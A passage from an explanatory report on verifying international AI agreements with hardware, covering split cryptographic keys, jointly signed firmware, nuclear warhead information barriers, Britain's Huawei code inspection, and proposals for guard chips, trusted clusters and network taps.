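Signing works in a similar way. For signature number j, each card supplies Rᵢ = rᵢG, where rᵢ is a fresh secret number, and the host adds these to get R. With H for the hash function, each card then calculates

e = H(R ‖ H(m) ‖ j)

σᵢ = rᵢ − xᵢe

The host adds the three σᵢ to get σ, and the signature is the pair (σ, e). To check it, a verifier calculates σG + eY, which equals R if the signature is genuine, and confirms that hashing the result with the message and j gives e. A card must never use the same rᵢ for two messages, because anyone could then solve the two equations for xᵢ. Each card therefore rejects any signature number it has already used.

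Mavroudis and colleagues claim that one honest card in a group is enough to keep the key secret and prevent forged signatures, even if the other cards and the host collude. Their security proof for signatures assumes that a variant of the problem of recovering x from xG is hard. The proof covers only a fixed number of signing requests, and its guarantee weakens rapidly as that number grows. A and B would want a scheme with a stronger proof before using such a device to sign thousands of reports.

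Splitting the key added very little time. Decryption took 119 milliseconds and signing took 517, and using several cards instead of one added less than 1%. Creating a key with three cards took 303 milliseconds longer than with one, and each further card added about 90 milliseconds. The 40 groups of cards, working in parallel, performed 315 decryptions or 77 signatures a second. This is more than enough for signing test results, but the cards could not run even a small language model.

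Myst needs all three cards in a group to take part, so two hostile cards cannot steal the key, but one can block every request. With a threshold of two out of three, the group would still work if one card failed, but two hostile cards could steal the key. Mavroudis and colleagues chose secrecy because a card that stops working is easier to notice and replace than one that leaks. Several groups can also share the same key in case cards wear out, but a hostile manufacturer with a card in every group could still stop all 40 groups at once.

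Myst is also vulnerable to failures with a shared cause. If one company designed all the chips, the system would protect only against trojans added during manufacture. The cards also run the same program, and Mavroudis's team assumes that the people who write and load it can be trusted. The team names five manufacturers with their own foundries, including NXP, Samsung and Infineon. A and B could each supply a card from a manufacturer of their own choice, so neither would have to estimate how honest the other manufacturers are. They would still have to review the common program together, but it is far smaller than the software of an AI server.

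### Signal's three enclaves

Split keys are already in use outside the laboratory. Connell, Fang and colleagues describe SVR3 in *Secret Key Recovery in a Global-Scale End-to-End Encryption System*. The messaging service Signal developed SVR3 with researchers at UC Berkeley to let people who have lost their phones recover the key to their message history. It divides each secret between enclaves that use Intel's SGX in Microsoft's cloud, AMD's SEV-SNP in Google's cloud, and Nitro in Amazon's cloud. An attacker who broke two of these enclaves and the clouds around them would still not have the secret.

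According to USENIX (2024), the computing association that published the work, SVR3 was the first system in use to split keys across different enclaves and cloud providers. By July 2024, Signal had rolled out part of it to millions of users, with capacity for more than 500 million. Recovering a key takes 365 milliseconds, and the system costs a quarter of a cent per user per year. A and B could therefore expect the method to be cheap and practical for small secrets.

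The Intel and AMD enclaves both have the weakness that researchers exploited in 2025. An attacker with physical access to both might need only one technique to get two of the three shares, leaving Nitro as the main obstacle. The companies SVR3 depends on are also all American. Signal's users may accept that, but if A were the United States, B would fear that A's government could order all the companies to cooperate.

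### Firmware that needs both signatures

A and B could use split keys to control the firmware on a shared device. On an OpenTitan chip, they could replace the Silicon Creator's public key with a joint one. The chip would then accept a new ROM_EXT, the stage that loads after the ROM, only if both had helped sign it. The chip could check this signature like any other if A and B used a threshold scheme that produces the type of signature its ROM expects. Alternatively, the ROM could hold two public keys and require a separate signature for each. This would need different ROM code, but the separate signatures would also record who had signed.

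Before signing, each state would compile the published source code itself and check that the resulting file was identical to the other's. A hidden change by B's programmers would then have to get past A's reviewers, and vice versa. Both states could still sign code containing a flaw that only one of them had noticed.

Several proposals for AI verification include joint control of this kind. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests that the power to change a device's rules could belong to anyone from the chip's owner to "a quorum of states". *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* sketches an update procedure in which a device requires signatures from several parties. Baker and colleagues recommend that multiple parties approve any use of verification equipment to enforce a rule, because such power is easy to abuse.

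Joint control also gives each state a veto over repairs. If researchers found a serious flaw, A could delay its signature while its intelligence services exploited the flaw on B's machines. The agreement could let either state suspend the old firmware on its own but require both states' signatures to install a new version. Either state could then shut down the other's machines, though some states might want that power. Aarne and Petrie discuss mutual vetoes over computing as a way to give a state that is behind in AI some leverage over the leader.

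All of this depends on the chip checking signatures correctly. A trojan in the ROM or in the circuit that compares hashes could make the chip accept firmware signed with a third, secret key. Splitting the signing key protects against a dishonest official or a stolen key, but A and B still have to inspect the chip.

### A model key in two halves

The same method can control who decrypts a model. Suppose B encrypts its weights with a key K, gives A a random share a, and keeps b = K ⊕ a. B trained the model and still has an unencrypted copy, so A's share cannot stop B from using that copy elsewhere. The shares control access only to the encrypted copy, which B might have placed in a neutral country or in A's data centre. Aarne and Petrie, for example, consider agreements in which a leading state lets others use its model without being able to extract the weights.

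To run the encrypted copy, A and B could adapt the exchange that Schnabl and colleagues used for audits. A processor running the jointly signed firmware sends both states an attestation with a fresh public key. Each state checks the attestation and sends back its share of K, encrypted with the public key. The processor combines the shares, decrypts the weights and runs the test.

Either state can refuse to send its share. A would refuse if the firmware had changed, and B would refuse if it suspected that someone had moved or opened the machine. Bribing officials on only one side is not enough to unlock the model.

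Once the processor has combined the shares, however, it holds the whole key and the decrypted model. If the processor contains a trojan, splitting the key only delays the theft. Replacing K after every test would make a stolen key useless for decrypting later copies, but would not help if the weights had leaked.

A forged attestation would be just as damaging. Someone with a copy of the processor's attestation key could persuade both states to send their shares to an ordinary computer. A and B could demand attestations from two roots of trust, one from each side, so that a thief would need two keys. But both attestations would cover the same processor, and neither would rule out a trojan in its arithmetic circuits.

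In principle, the devices could run the model without ever assembling it, as Myst's cards use a key that none of them holds. Myst can do this cheaply because its cards multiply their secret shares only by values that they all know, so the host can simply add the results. A neural network that keeps both its weights and its inputs secret has to multiply one secret by another. If two devices hold shares of a weight w and an input v, the product is

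(w₁ + w₂)(v₁ + v₂) = w₁v₁ + w₁v₂ + w₂v₁ + w₂v₂

Neither device can calculate the two middle terms alone, because each term combines a secret from one device with a secret from the other. Secure multi-party computation protocols let the devices calculate these terms together by exchanging masked data, but the exchanges greatly slow down a language model, because even a small one needs billions of multiplications per token.

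Cankaya's long-term alternative is a zero-knowledge proof, which would let B run the model on its own hardware and prove the result to A without revealing the weights. He cites zkLLM, which took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model had processed 2,048 tokens correctly. At that rate, a test with 100,000 tokens would take about 11 hours, and frontier models are much larger. A would also still have to check that the model in the proof was the one B had deployed.

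## Equipment and code examined by distrustful states: arms control and Huawei

Rival governments faced a version of A and B's problem long before AI. Since the late 1980s, weapons laboratories have tried to build an instrument that could confirm an object is a genuine nuclear warhead without revealing its design. The main difficulty has been trusting the instrument. Later, Britain spent a decade inspecting the software of Huawei, a Chinese supplier it did not fully trust. The main difficulty there was confirming that the code inspectors read was the code in use.

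### One instrument for two suspicious parties

Treaties between the United States and Russia have counted warheads indirectly, through the missiles, submarines and bombers that carry them. Yan and Glaser, in *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament*, expect that a future treaty might limit all warheads, including those in storage. Inspectors would then have to check individual weapons. The plutonium and uranium in a warhead emit gamma rays whose spectrum (the number of rays at each energy) depends on the materials, their mass and their arrangement. A good detector can use the spectrum to expose a fake, but the spectrum would also help a rival work out the design.

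Arms-control specialists call the warhead's owner the host and the other party the inspector. The host corresponds to B, the prover, and the inspector to A, the verifier. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) defines what each party requires of the instrument. Through authentication, the inspector gains confidence that the instrument works as expected and that nobody has tampered with it. Through certification, the host gains confidence that the instrument is safe to use near a nuclear weapon and neither stores nor transmits secrets.

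An information barrier is meant to satisfy both. It takes and analyses the full measurement inside a closed system and displays only a simple result, such as a green or red light. Anderson, Beach and Finney (2012), in *Verification of Nuclear Weapon Dismantlement*, reproduce a design in which data can leave the sensitive part only through a one-way path such as an optical fibre, and a "security watchdog" reacts if someone opens the enclosure.

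The barrier can analyse the measurement in two ways. The attribute approach checks properties the parties have agreed on, such as whether the object contains more than two kilograms of plutonium. The template approach compares the object with a reference warhead, which inspectors might choose at random from deployed missiles. Templates are harder to cheat, but somebody has to store the reference measurement, which is itself secret.

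Neither approach solves the problem of who handles the instrument last. New START, the US–Russian treaty that expired in February 2026, required inspectors to send their equipment to the host country 30 days before an inspection. The host could partly disassemble it during an eight-hour examination, with an inspector present, and stored it in the host's own building between uses. Vavrek and colleagues point out that certification gives the host a prime opportunity to tamper. The inspector might want to take the instrument home afterwards to look for changes, but the host has reason to refuse, because an instrument that has measured a real warhead may still contain secrets.

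### The Trilateral Initiative and the American systems

Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States proposed one of the first information barriers, CIVET, in 1988. CIVET used an Intel 186 processor and custom software without a general-purpose operating system. During the 1990s, American laboratories tried it on warheads and warhead components.

The Trilateral Initiative (1996–2002) brought together the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate. Scientists at VNIIEF, a Russian weapons laboratory, designed a barrier called AVNG with support from the American laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore. It tested whether plutonium was present, whether there was more than two kilograms of it, and whether the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 was below 0.1, as it is in weapons material. Three yes-or-no results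 reveal at most three bits about an object, provided the barrier contains no hidden channel.

The initiative ended before VNIIEF had finished the AVNG. Work continued under a separate US–Russian agreement, and in June 2009 the laboratory demonstrated the system at Sarov to an audience from both countries. The system measured reference samples containing several kilograms of plutonium, in both secure and open modes. The demonstration was an achievement in joint engineering, but a test on reference samples could not show whether the system would behave the same way with a warhead, when the host would have a reason to cheat.

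American laboratories built their own attribute system in support of the initiative and showed it to Russian officials at Los Alamos in August 2000. Four computers collected data from the detectors and a fifth combined the results, which covered six properties of plutonium. Such systems could have been used at the Mayak storage facility in Russia, where the United States wanted evidence that the plutonium came from weapons. Russia eventually decided to store only plutonium it had converted into unclassified forms, so nobody used the attribute measurements there.

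Sandia National Laboratories developed a template system, the Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS), between 1999 and 2001. In tests at Pantex, the American plant that assembles and dismantles warheads, it reliably identified several types of weapon and component. *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and colleagues, 2020) reports that an earlier version had worked at Pantex since 1994, and that TRIS could recognise an object from the counts in only 16 energy bands. The use at Pantex shows that the method works, but the Americans were checking their own warheads with their own equipment.

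For a later American system, the Next Generation Attribute Measurement System (2005–2008), designers bought ordinary commercial parts through what they called blind buying, in which the seller does not know what a part is for and so has no reason to supply an altered one. But the system ran Windows XP Embedded, and no inspector could examine all of that code or the processor it ran on.

### The UK–Norway Initiative

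In 2007, Britain and Norway began the first joint attempt by a country with nuclear weapons and a country without them to develop an information barrier. To avoid handling secrets, they built a mock bomb called Odin with radioactive cobalt and sodium in place of plutonium. Their first prototype barrier confirmed the presence of cobalt-60, and they designed a second to measure the ratio of two plutonium isotopes.

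The second prototype consisted of custom-made modules with an eight-bit microcontroller, a small processor running at 16 MHz. The partners published the software and circuit diagrams, so outsiders could study how the modules fitted together. But the microcontroller was a commercial part, and Britain and Norway would have had to inspect its circuits separately.

The two countries are also NATO allies, so neither had a strong motive to attack the prototype. A and B would.

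### A warhead detector built from an Apple IIe

In *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, Kütt and Glaser (2019) built an information barrier from an Apple IIe, a home computer of the early 1980s, to avoid modern processors. The Apple IIe's processor, the MOS 6502, dates from the 1970s and has 4,237 transistors.

They gave two reasons for choosing such an old chip. First, it has so little computing power that hiding a function in it would be extremely difficult. Second, its designers could not plausibly have prepared a back door for a warhead detector whose hardware and software were specified 40 years later. The second reason depends only on when the chip was designed, so it holds even if the designers were dishonest.

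The 6502 is also unusually easy to check. Hobbyists photographed the chip, reconstructed its complete circuit, and later built a working copy from individual transistors. Its features are about 8 microns wide, so even Huang's infrared camera should resolve them.

Kütt and Glaser connected the computer to a standard sodium-iodide detector through two circuit boards of their own design. One supplied high voltage, and the other turned each pulse from the detector into a number. The software sorted 262,144 gamma rays into 256 channels by energy and then merged these into 12 wide bands. It compared them with the reference using a chi-squared test. Write Mᵢ for the count in band i and Tᵢ for the reference count:

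χ² = Σ (Mᵢ − Tᵢ)² / Tᵢ

The sum runs over the 12 bands, and the object matches the reference unless the total is too large to be explained by chance. Kütt and Glaser set the limit at 100 for their demonstration and left the actual limit to negotiators, who would have to allow for differences in age and manufacture between genuine warheads.

The researchers used a cobalt-60 source as the reference object and added a weak caesium-137 source to represent a fake. In 150 measurements of each, the values for the two objects were clearly separate. At a typical rate of 2,000 gamma rays a second, one measurement would take two to three minutes. The program occupied about 4,000 bytes, small enough for two governments to check every instruction.

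The experiment shows that a very simple computer can do the job, at least with laboratory sources. Kütt and Glaser did not test it on a warhead, and they had not yet shown that their chip was genuine. Factories still make the 6502, so a host could present a new, altered chip as an old one. To rule this out, Kütt and Glaser planned to examine the circuit with X-ray microscopy or confirm the age of the parts. The other chips on the boards need the same scrutiny, because a rigged converter could send false numbers to a genuine processor.

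### Detectors without software

Two other groups have tried to leave out the processor. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, sent neutrons through an object into detectors filled with a gel, in which the neutrons produce visible bubbles. Before the inspection, the host secretly preloads each detector with bubbles. If a genuine warhead would add Tᵢ bubbles to detector i, the host preloads N − Tᵢ, where N is an agreed total. A genuine object then gives

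(N − Tᵢ) + Tᵢ = N

in every detector, apart from random noise. The inspector sees the same total everywhere and learns nothing about the object's shape. A different object adds a different number of bubbles, and the totals no longer match.

A dishonest host could prepare preloads that fit a fake. The inspector therefore randomly assigns the preloaded detectors to the objects, including the reference warhead. If the host presents nine fakes alongside one genuine reference, and prepares nine preloads for the fakes and one for the reference, the reference has a one-in-ten chance of getting its matching preload. If a mismatch goes undetected 10% of the time, the host's chance of success is at most 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 19%, and repeating the test reduces it.

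In the experiment, aluminium and steel cubes represented the parts of a warhead. The method clearly detected three of four altered arrangements. The signal was weaker for the fourth, in which one aluminium cube replaced a steel one, and the team thought a stricter test or more repetitions were needed.

In *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) kept the electronics but built them from about 500 separate parts, such as resistors and transistors, most of them large enough to handle. Neutrons of different energies arrive at different times, and uranium-235 absorbs some energies more than others. The circuit counts only the neutrons that arrive in two agreed time windows and shows the total on a row of lights, without ever recording a spectrum. Only 15 parts carry the raw signal, so the host can concentrate its search for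 leaks on those.

The circuit distinguished highly enriched uranium from depleted uranium by six standard deviations, a difference far too large to be chance. But Kowitt and colleagues have not worked out a full procedure for certifying the circuit. They also leave for later work the detector, its power supply and the cables, any of which could falsify a count before it reached the circuit.

### Choosing which units to open

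Random selection addresses the problem that neither party can fully examine the unit it will use. The supplier delivers several identical units, and the other side picks some to dismantle and others to use. The dismantled units have never measured a warhead, so they contain no secrets. The units that are used can stay with the host.

In the version that Kowitt and colleagues take from earlier work, the inspector supplies n copies. The host destroys n − 2 of them during its checks, and the parties use the remaining two interchangeably. The group gives the chance that a malicious substitution escapes as

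p = 2 / [n(n − 1)]

This is the chance that two particular units are the two survivors. With ten copies it is 1 in 45, or about 2%. The formula fits an attack that needs both surviving units to be compromised, for example because the parties would notice if their results disagreed, but a leak needs only one compromised unit. If the inspector alters one of n units, the chance that it survives is 2/n, or 20% with ten copies. To bring this down to 2%, the inspector would have to supply 100 copies. As with sampled chips, these odds hold only if the host recognises an altered unit when it takes one apart.

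The procedure suits a box of cheap parts better than an AI server. It also protects only the side that chooses, so if the host has had access to the units, the inspector must also make a selection. Philippe and colleagues have the host make the bubble detectors, but let the inspector choose which ones to use and take the others home to check.

Another precaution is to supply an information barrier's hardware and firmware separately, which Brotz, Polack and colleagues (2024) consider in *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware*. The benefit is similar to that of using an old processor, because it is harder to build a useful trojan into hardware without knowing what software it will run.

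Vavrek and colleagues look for tampering by testing the whole instrument before and after the host has had it. The inspector feeds in a secret sequence of random settings, such as detector voltages, and records the output. When the instrument comes back, the inspector repeats the sequence and checks whether the outputs agree within the expected noise. In one trial attack, altered software duplicated 10% of the gamma rays during the expected inspection period, so that a warhead with 10% of its material missing would look complete. The attackers had changed only a supporting library, so a hash of the analysis program would still have matched. The method detected this kind of tampering and one other. However, the instrument must be clean at the first test, and the method does not reassure a host who suspects that the inspector rigged the instrument beforehand.

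### What three decades of work produced

Some writers on AI verification summarise this history as a failure to build trusted electronics for anything beyond very simple chips. The prototypes that Kütt and Glaser reviewed do not fit that description, because most of them were ordinary computers:

| System | Main processor | Software | Furthest test described |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIVET | Intel 186 | Custom | American trials on warheads and components |
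| American attribute system of 2000 | Intel 386 and 486 | DOS and Windows | Demonstration to Russian officials |
| TRIS | 586-class | DOS | Weapons and components at Pantex |
| Next Generation Attribute Measurement System | x86, with a small 8051 chip as the barrier | Windows XP and custom code | Working prototype |
| UK–Norway prototype | ATmega 2560 | Custom, published | Radioactive sources in place of plutonium |
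| Apple IIe prototype | MOS 6502 | Custom, published | Radioactive laboratory sources |

These systems could make the measurements, but Kütt and Glaser concluded in 2019 that no system had ever met their two conditions for success at the same time: the host would not object to measuring a classified object, and the inspector would have high confidence in the result. So the work had not produced very simple devices that both sides trusted, at least for confirming warheads. The simplest designs are among the newest and have not gone beyond the laboratory.

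Under New START, the United States and Russia accepted one kind of electronic instrument for inspections, neutron detectors with commercial counters. The detectors mainly confirmed that an object on a missile or bomber was not nuclear, so a reading close to the natural background revealed little. Authentication consisted largely of holding a radioactive source near the detector to see whether the count rose. Vavrek and colleagues report little or no testing for tampering in the counter's software. The two governments accepted the instrument because it had to do very little, and it reached the highest level of maturity without anyone proving that its chips could be trusted.

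No accepted method exists for proving that an electronic system is free of hidden vulnerabilities. Vavrek and colleagues still called authentication an open problem in 2024. Kowitt and colleagues, citing Yan and Glaser's *Nuclear Warhead Verification* (2015), wrote two years later that current inspection techniques could not rule out undeclared logic among the millions of transistors in a digital chip. The inspection experiments on 28 nm chips suggest that this is slightly too pessimistic about finding added cells, but they do not provide a way to prove that a system has no hidden vulnerabilities.

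It is harder to say how much of the failure was technical. Kütt and Glaser blame the lack of trust in the electronics. But Kowitt and colleagues note that no state has yet tried to confirm the dismantling of another's warheads under an arms-control agreement, so no government has had to choose between accepting an imperfect instrument and losing a treaty it wanted. Governments that badly wanted an AI agreement might accept more risk, but A and B have no example of this in the nuclear record.

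### Huawei's evaluation centre in Britain

Huawei's equipment entered Britain's telephone and broadband networks after BT chose the company as a supplier in 2005. The British government worried that China might use the equipment for spying or sabotage. In November 2010, Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury under an arrangement with the government. The centre examined the Huawei products that British operators used, and the company gave it access to the products' source code.

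Huawei paid for the centre and employed its staff, who held high-level British security clearances. In 2013 Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee criticised this as too close to letting the company police itself. The government kept the arrangement but gave GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, a leading part in senior appointments. The government also set up an Oversight Board in 2014. A senior GCHQ official chaired the board and continued to do so after becoming head of the agency's new National Cyber Security Centre. A Huawei executive was deputy chair, and other members came from government departments and telephone companies. Outside auditors checked each year that Huawei's headquarters was not directing the centre's work.

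The arrangement produced findings unfavorable to Huawei. In its 2018 report, the board could give only limited assurance that Britain had dealt with the risks to national security. Its 2019 report described serious and systematic defects in Huawei's software engineering. One software release contained 70 complete copies of four different versions of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, so a programmer who fixed a flaw in one copy could easily miss the others. The National Cyber Security Centre did not believe that interference by the Chinese state had caused the defects, but they still posed a risk because an attacker can exploit an accidental flaw as easily as a planted one.

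### Source code on the desk and software in the network

The board's most relevant finding for A and B was that reading Huawei's source code did not establish what Britain's networks were running. A compiler translates source code into a binary, the file of instructions that a processor executes. Inspectors can read the source, but the operator installs the binary. To connect the two, inspectors have to compile the source themselves and compare the result with the shipped file. The board called a match binary equivalence. Write s for the source code, e for the tools and settings that the company used, C for compilation and b for the shipped binary. The inspectors want to confirm that

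C(s, e) = b

This is easy only if they know e exactly and the tools always give the same output. Many tools insert the date, the name of a folder or the results of steps that finish in an unpredictable order. Two untampered builds of the same source may then differ in thousands of places, and a malicious change could go unnoticed among them.

Huawei's build process was too disorderly for a reliable comparison of source code and binaries. In its 2019 report, more than eight years after the centre opened, the board said that attempts to reproduce a small number of products had exposed deeper faults in that process. Until Huawei corrected them, the board could not be confident that the source code in Banbury was precisely the code used to build the binaries in British networks. It also could not assume that a fix in one version of a product had reached another. In 2020 the board reported progress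 on reproducing builds, but its overall assurance remained limited.

Even a perfect match would have left two gaps. If Huawei's compiler secretly added a back door, inspectors who used the same compiler would reproduce it. An operator, or someone who had broken into its network, could also install a different binary after the inspection. Hashing the installed file narrows the second gap for software.

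The same gaps exist for chips, but they are much harder to close:

| What inspectors need to know | For software | For a chip |
|---|---|---|
| Is the design honest? | Read and test the source code | Read and test the RTL |
| Does the version for delivery implement it? | Compile the source again and compare the files | Compare the layout with the RTL |
| Is the delivered item a true copy? | Hash the delivered file | Photograph the silicon, usually destroying the chip |
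| Is it the item now in use? | Hash the installed file | Identify the chip and guard it, or inspect it in place |

Huawei's source code therefore corresponds to the published RTL of OpenTitan or Caliptra. A and B could avoid some of Britain's trouble by requiring reproducible builds before anyone writes the firmware. Making builds reproducible is slow once a company has years of products built with undocumented tools.

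In July 2020 the British government banned purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment from the end of that year and ordered operators to remove existing equipment by the end of 2027. New American sanctions had restricted Huawei's access to chips and design tools, and the National Cyber Security Centre judged that the company would have to change its supply chain so much that Britain could no longer manage the risk. Ten years of experience with the old products did not transfer to products with different chips. A and B could face the same setback whenever export controls or a new generation of AI processors forced them to change suppliers.

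### How far the comparison goes

A warhead detector does simpler computation than an AI processor. The 6502 uses 4,237 transistors to compare 12 numbers with 12 others. Nvidia's H100, an AI processor introduced in 2022, has about 80 billion, or roughly 19 million times as many. If a 6502 needed 100 clock cycles for each multiplication and addition, it would take more than nine days to produce one token with an 8-billion-parameter model, even if it could hold the weights. A and B could still use very simple or very old electronics for narrow tasks, such as counting, comparing two results or controlling a switch.

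Warhead detectors can also discard almost all the information at the start, as Kowitt's circuit does, because their designers know in advance which few numbers matter, but a processor that tests an AI model has to handle all the weights. Since a warhead's radiation hardly changes from year to year, one good detector could serve for decades, whereas AI hardware changes every few years.

Britain had more power over Huawei than A would have over B under a treaty. As a customer, Britain could refuse to buy, so Huawei had a commercial reason to open its code and pay for the inspection. Neither side of a treaty could make that threat, and B might demand equal access to A's designs, whereas Britain did not have to let China inspect anything in return. British operators also had the equipment in their own buildings and could test, isolate or remove it when they chose, while A would have to rely on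 a machine in B's data centre.

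## Proposals for AI agreements: a jointly trusted chip or none

Researchers who study AI agreements disagree about whether A and B should try to build a chip that both trust. Supporters want the two sides to design it openly, supervise its manufacture and inspect samples. Opponents would let each side use chips that only it trusts, but contain those chips so that they can do little harm to the other side. Both groups have published designs since 2024, but only some parts of those designs exist as working hardware.

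### What joint trust would require

Baker and colleagues write that at each layer, from the chip up to the program that tests the model, A and B have to obtain the design, confirm that the machine uses it, search it for weaknesses, and repair or avoid the ones they find.

Software is the easier part. A hypervisor, the program that keeps virtual machines apart, can be as short as tens of thousands of lines of code. One security expert told the RAND team that such a program would suit even high-stakes uses after extensive auditing. If reviewers find a flaw, programmers can patch it.

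Inspectors have to delayer sampled chips or supervise the factory to confirm that the machine uses the agreed hardware design. If they find a flaw in the silicon, they may have to revoke the chip's keys or stop relying on the chip. Baker and colleagues call the open problem of comparing a scanned layout with the RTL "hardware design attestation".

Engineers would then have to develop thoroughly vetted open designs for secure boot, enclaves and tamper protection, and chipmakers would have to adopt them. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) expect that new features inside AI chips might need the active help of companies such as Nvidia and Huawei, and that chips with these features would take several years to become a meaningful share of all AI hardware. Baker's team calculates that replacing four million Nvidia H100s at $30,000 each would cost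 $120 billion. The companies would also have to show their designs to a rival's engineers. Thieves have reportedly taken much of this material already, so the companies may lose less by sharing it than it appears.

### A guard beside each AI chip

The guard processors proposed as flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs) would leave A and B with less hardware to agree on, because the AI chip itself could stay closed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a guard that could save snapshots of the AI chip's memory or control which other chips the AI chip communicates with. An enclosure around both could destroy the AI chip if someone tried to open the enclosure. The *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) already required the whole mechanism to meet the strict standard of openness and tamper resistance that later flexHEG papers kept.

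A and B would then have to examine one small processor and a box instead of the AI chip's 80 billion transistors. But a trojan in the AI chip could give the guard a false copy of the chip's memory, and the guard, even if it worked correctly, might then approve a computation that never took place.

Aarne and Petrie consider three ways to get a guard that both sides accept. The quickest is to review and adapt an existing design, such as OpenTitan or Caliptra. They doubt that commercial security modules would be good enough, because companies rush to release chips and often tie these modules closely to their own processors.

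The second way is to design the guard from scratch, with engineers from each side justifying every choice to the other. Publishing a design might not be enough to remove suspicion. Aarne and Petrie recall speculation that the NSA, an American intelligence agency, planted subtle weaknesses in two published encryption standards. Such a weakness would be harder to introduce if A's engineers had to explain each constant and circuit and B's engineers could propose alternatives. Joint design may matter most for the enclosure, because engineers have no equivalent of a formal proof that a box resists tampering.

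The third way, a pair of guards that check each other, needs the least cooperation. The blocs could also put one enclosure inside another, so that an attacker would have to defeat both. Alternatively, A and B could build the enclosures for each other's AI chips, which would give each side a reason to make them strong. Aarne and Petrie warn against exchanging guards this way, because A could hide a flaw in the guards it builds for B and use that flaw to restrict B's chips unexpectedly.

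### Clusters that both sides secure

Most plans also need a trusted cluster, a small group of computers on which A can rerun some of B's work or test its models without learning B's secrets. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order" but lists it among the projects that must start early.

Baker and colleagues describe one version in which the two sides, A and B, don't need to trust the same chips. A supplies and operates the computers in an inner room, so it can rely on the results. B controls the outer room. It blocks cables and radio signals, checks what people carry out, and watches what appears on the operators' screens. Somebody could bribe B's guards, but B already accepts that risk in its own data centres.

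Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that A and B build, maintain and secure together. B's ordinary data centres would send A hashes of their code, models and data. B would later load the originals into the neutral centre, which would check that they match the hashes and test them against the rules. The hashes could come from the enclaves in existing AI chips or from new devices on the network cables. Using both would give A two sources of evidence that depend on different roots of trust.

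The neutral centre would still need fast AI processors, and Harack and colleagues consider it infeasible to verify the entire structure of a finished leading-edge chip. They also consider making one cooperatively an open problem, so A and B could jointly guard the building and still doubt the chips in it. Harack and colleagues rate rules on data-centre computing as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort. Their research priorities include a plan for the neutral centre and better ways to inspect and monitor its hardware.

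### Cankaya's case for separate chips

Cankaya advises researchers to give very low priority to general-purpose processors and AI accelerators that two rival states could both trust. His main reason is that nobody can prove that such a chip contains no trojan. He says dopant trojans, for example, are nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. This is somewhat overstated, given the results of Sugawara's team.

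Cankaya also argues that one trusted processor would not be enough. Every fast optical link contains a signal processor that turns light into bits, and a trojan there could alter data before it reached the trusted chip. Securing the supply chain for such parts takes years and expensive infrastructure, even if only one government has to trust them. He wants a system that A and B could deploy within weeks or months, because AI hardware already has long lead times. He is more pessimistic about a joint chip because of the long search for a trusted warhead detector.

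His alternative starts with network taps, devices that copy the traffic on a cable. A's taps go on the cables that connect groups of B's AI servers to the outside. The procedure is as follows:

1. Each tap hashes the traffic and sends A only the hashes. A fibre splitter gives B a copy of everything the tap sends.
2. B keeps the original traffic, calculates the hashes itself and checks that the tap has sent nothing else.
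3. A later chooses some of the hashes at random.
4. B loads the matching traffic into the guarded room with the three clusters that check each other's results.
5. The clusters confirm the hashes, rerun the computation and check whether it followed the rules.

B fails the check if it cannot produce data that match a hash. Cankaya and colleagues designed the taps to stop B from secretly sending out the results of undeclared work over these cables.

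A and B only have to inspect the simple parts that control where data can go: the splitters, the enclosures and the data diodes, which let data travel in one direction only. One end of a diode has a laser but no detector, and the other has a detector but no laser. B can attach splitters to watch for light travelling the wrong way. Cankaya describes this as placing the root of trust "in physics" in *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III*.

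### What the scheme still takes on trust

A must be able to trust its own devices, and Cankaya treats any chip that a state did not make and assemble at home as untrusted, even after inspection. A state without its own chip factory would therefore have no device to rely on unless it accepted an ally's. The rule also conflicts with his timetable. Engineers could build a prototype from commercial parts within months, but a version that meets his standard would need domestically made chips and perhaps years of work on the supply chain.

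The taps and A's cluster also sit in B's buildings. Cankaya does not expect seals or unclonable circuits alone to protect them, so he relies on cameras, sensors, guards and random inspections. He would choose inspectors from different backgrounds and have them watch one another. His draft does not specify how technicians would install the equipment securely or how to supply the guarded room with power safely. An attacker could also build a copy of the whole system and practise on it in secret.

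The taps also cannot reveal a data centre that A does not know about. Cankaya accepts this objection but leaves the problem outside his design because he considers it more political than technical. FlexHEGs have the same limitation. Aarne and Petrie would address it with registers of chip factories, AI chips and data centres, and they expect intelligence agencies to look for anything missing from the registers.

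One reader who commented on Cankaya's draft argued that exact repetition would require B to freeze its software and avoid many useful programs, because a single unpredictable component could change the result. This would slow honest work and encourage companies to move it to unmonitored computers. Cankaya replied that, in his tests, running a model with the same settings normally gave the same output. The reader accepted this for running models but not for training them.

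Training is harder to check in this scheme. Each tap can cover a group of a few hundred AI chips when B runs a finished model, but when B trains one, the groups may have to be as large as the whole training cluster, or the taps must capture the much heavier traffic inside it. A may also be unable to recheck samples of a training run with little computation, because each step depends on the last. Baker and colleagues describe rerunning random segments of training, but A might reproduce B's results only approximately, and B might be able to invent data that passes the check.

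Repeating work on different hardware may also take a lot of computing. An expert warned Baker's team that imitating an AI chip takes about 10,000 times as much computing as using the real one. If A checked one request in a million from a fleet of 200,000 chips with that overhead, each cluster would need the computing power of about 2,000 chips, far too many for the three racks Cankaya has in mind. His emulator imitates only the order of additions, so it may need much less computing.

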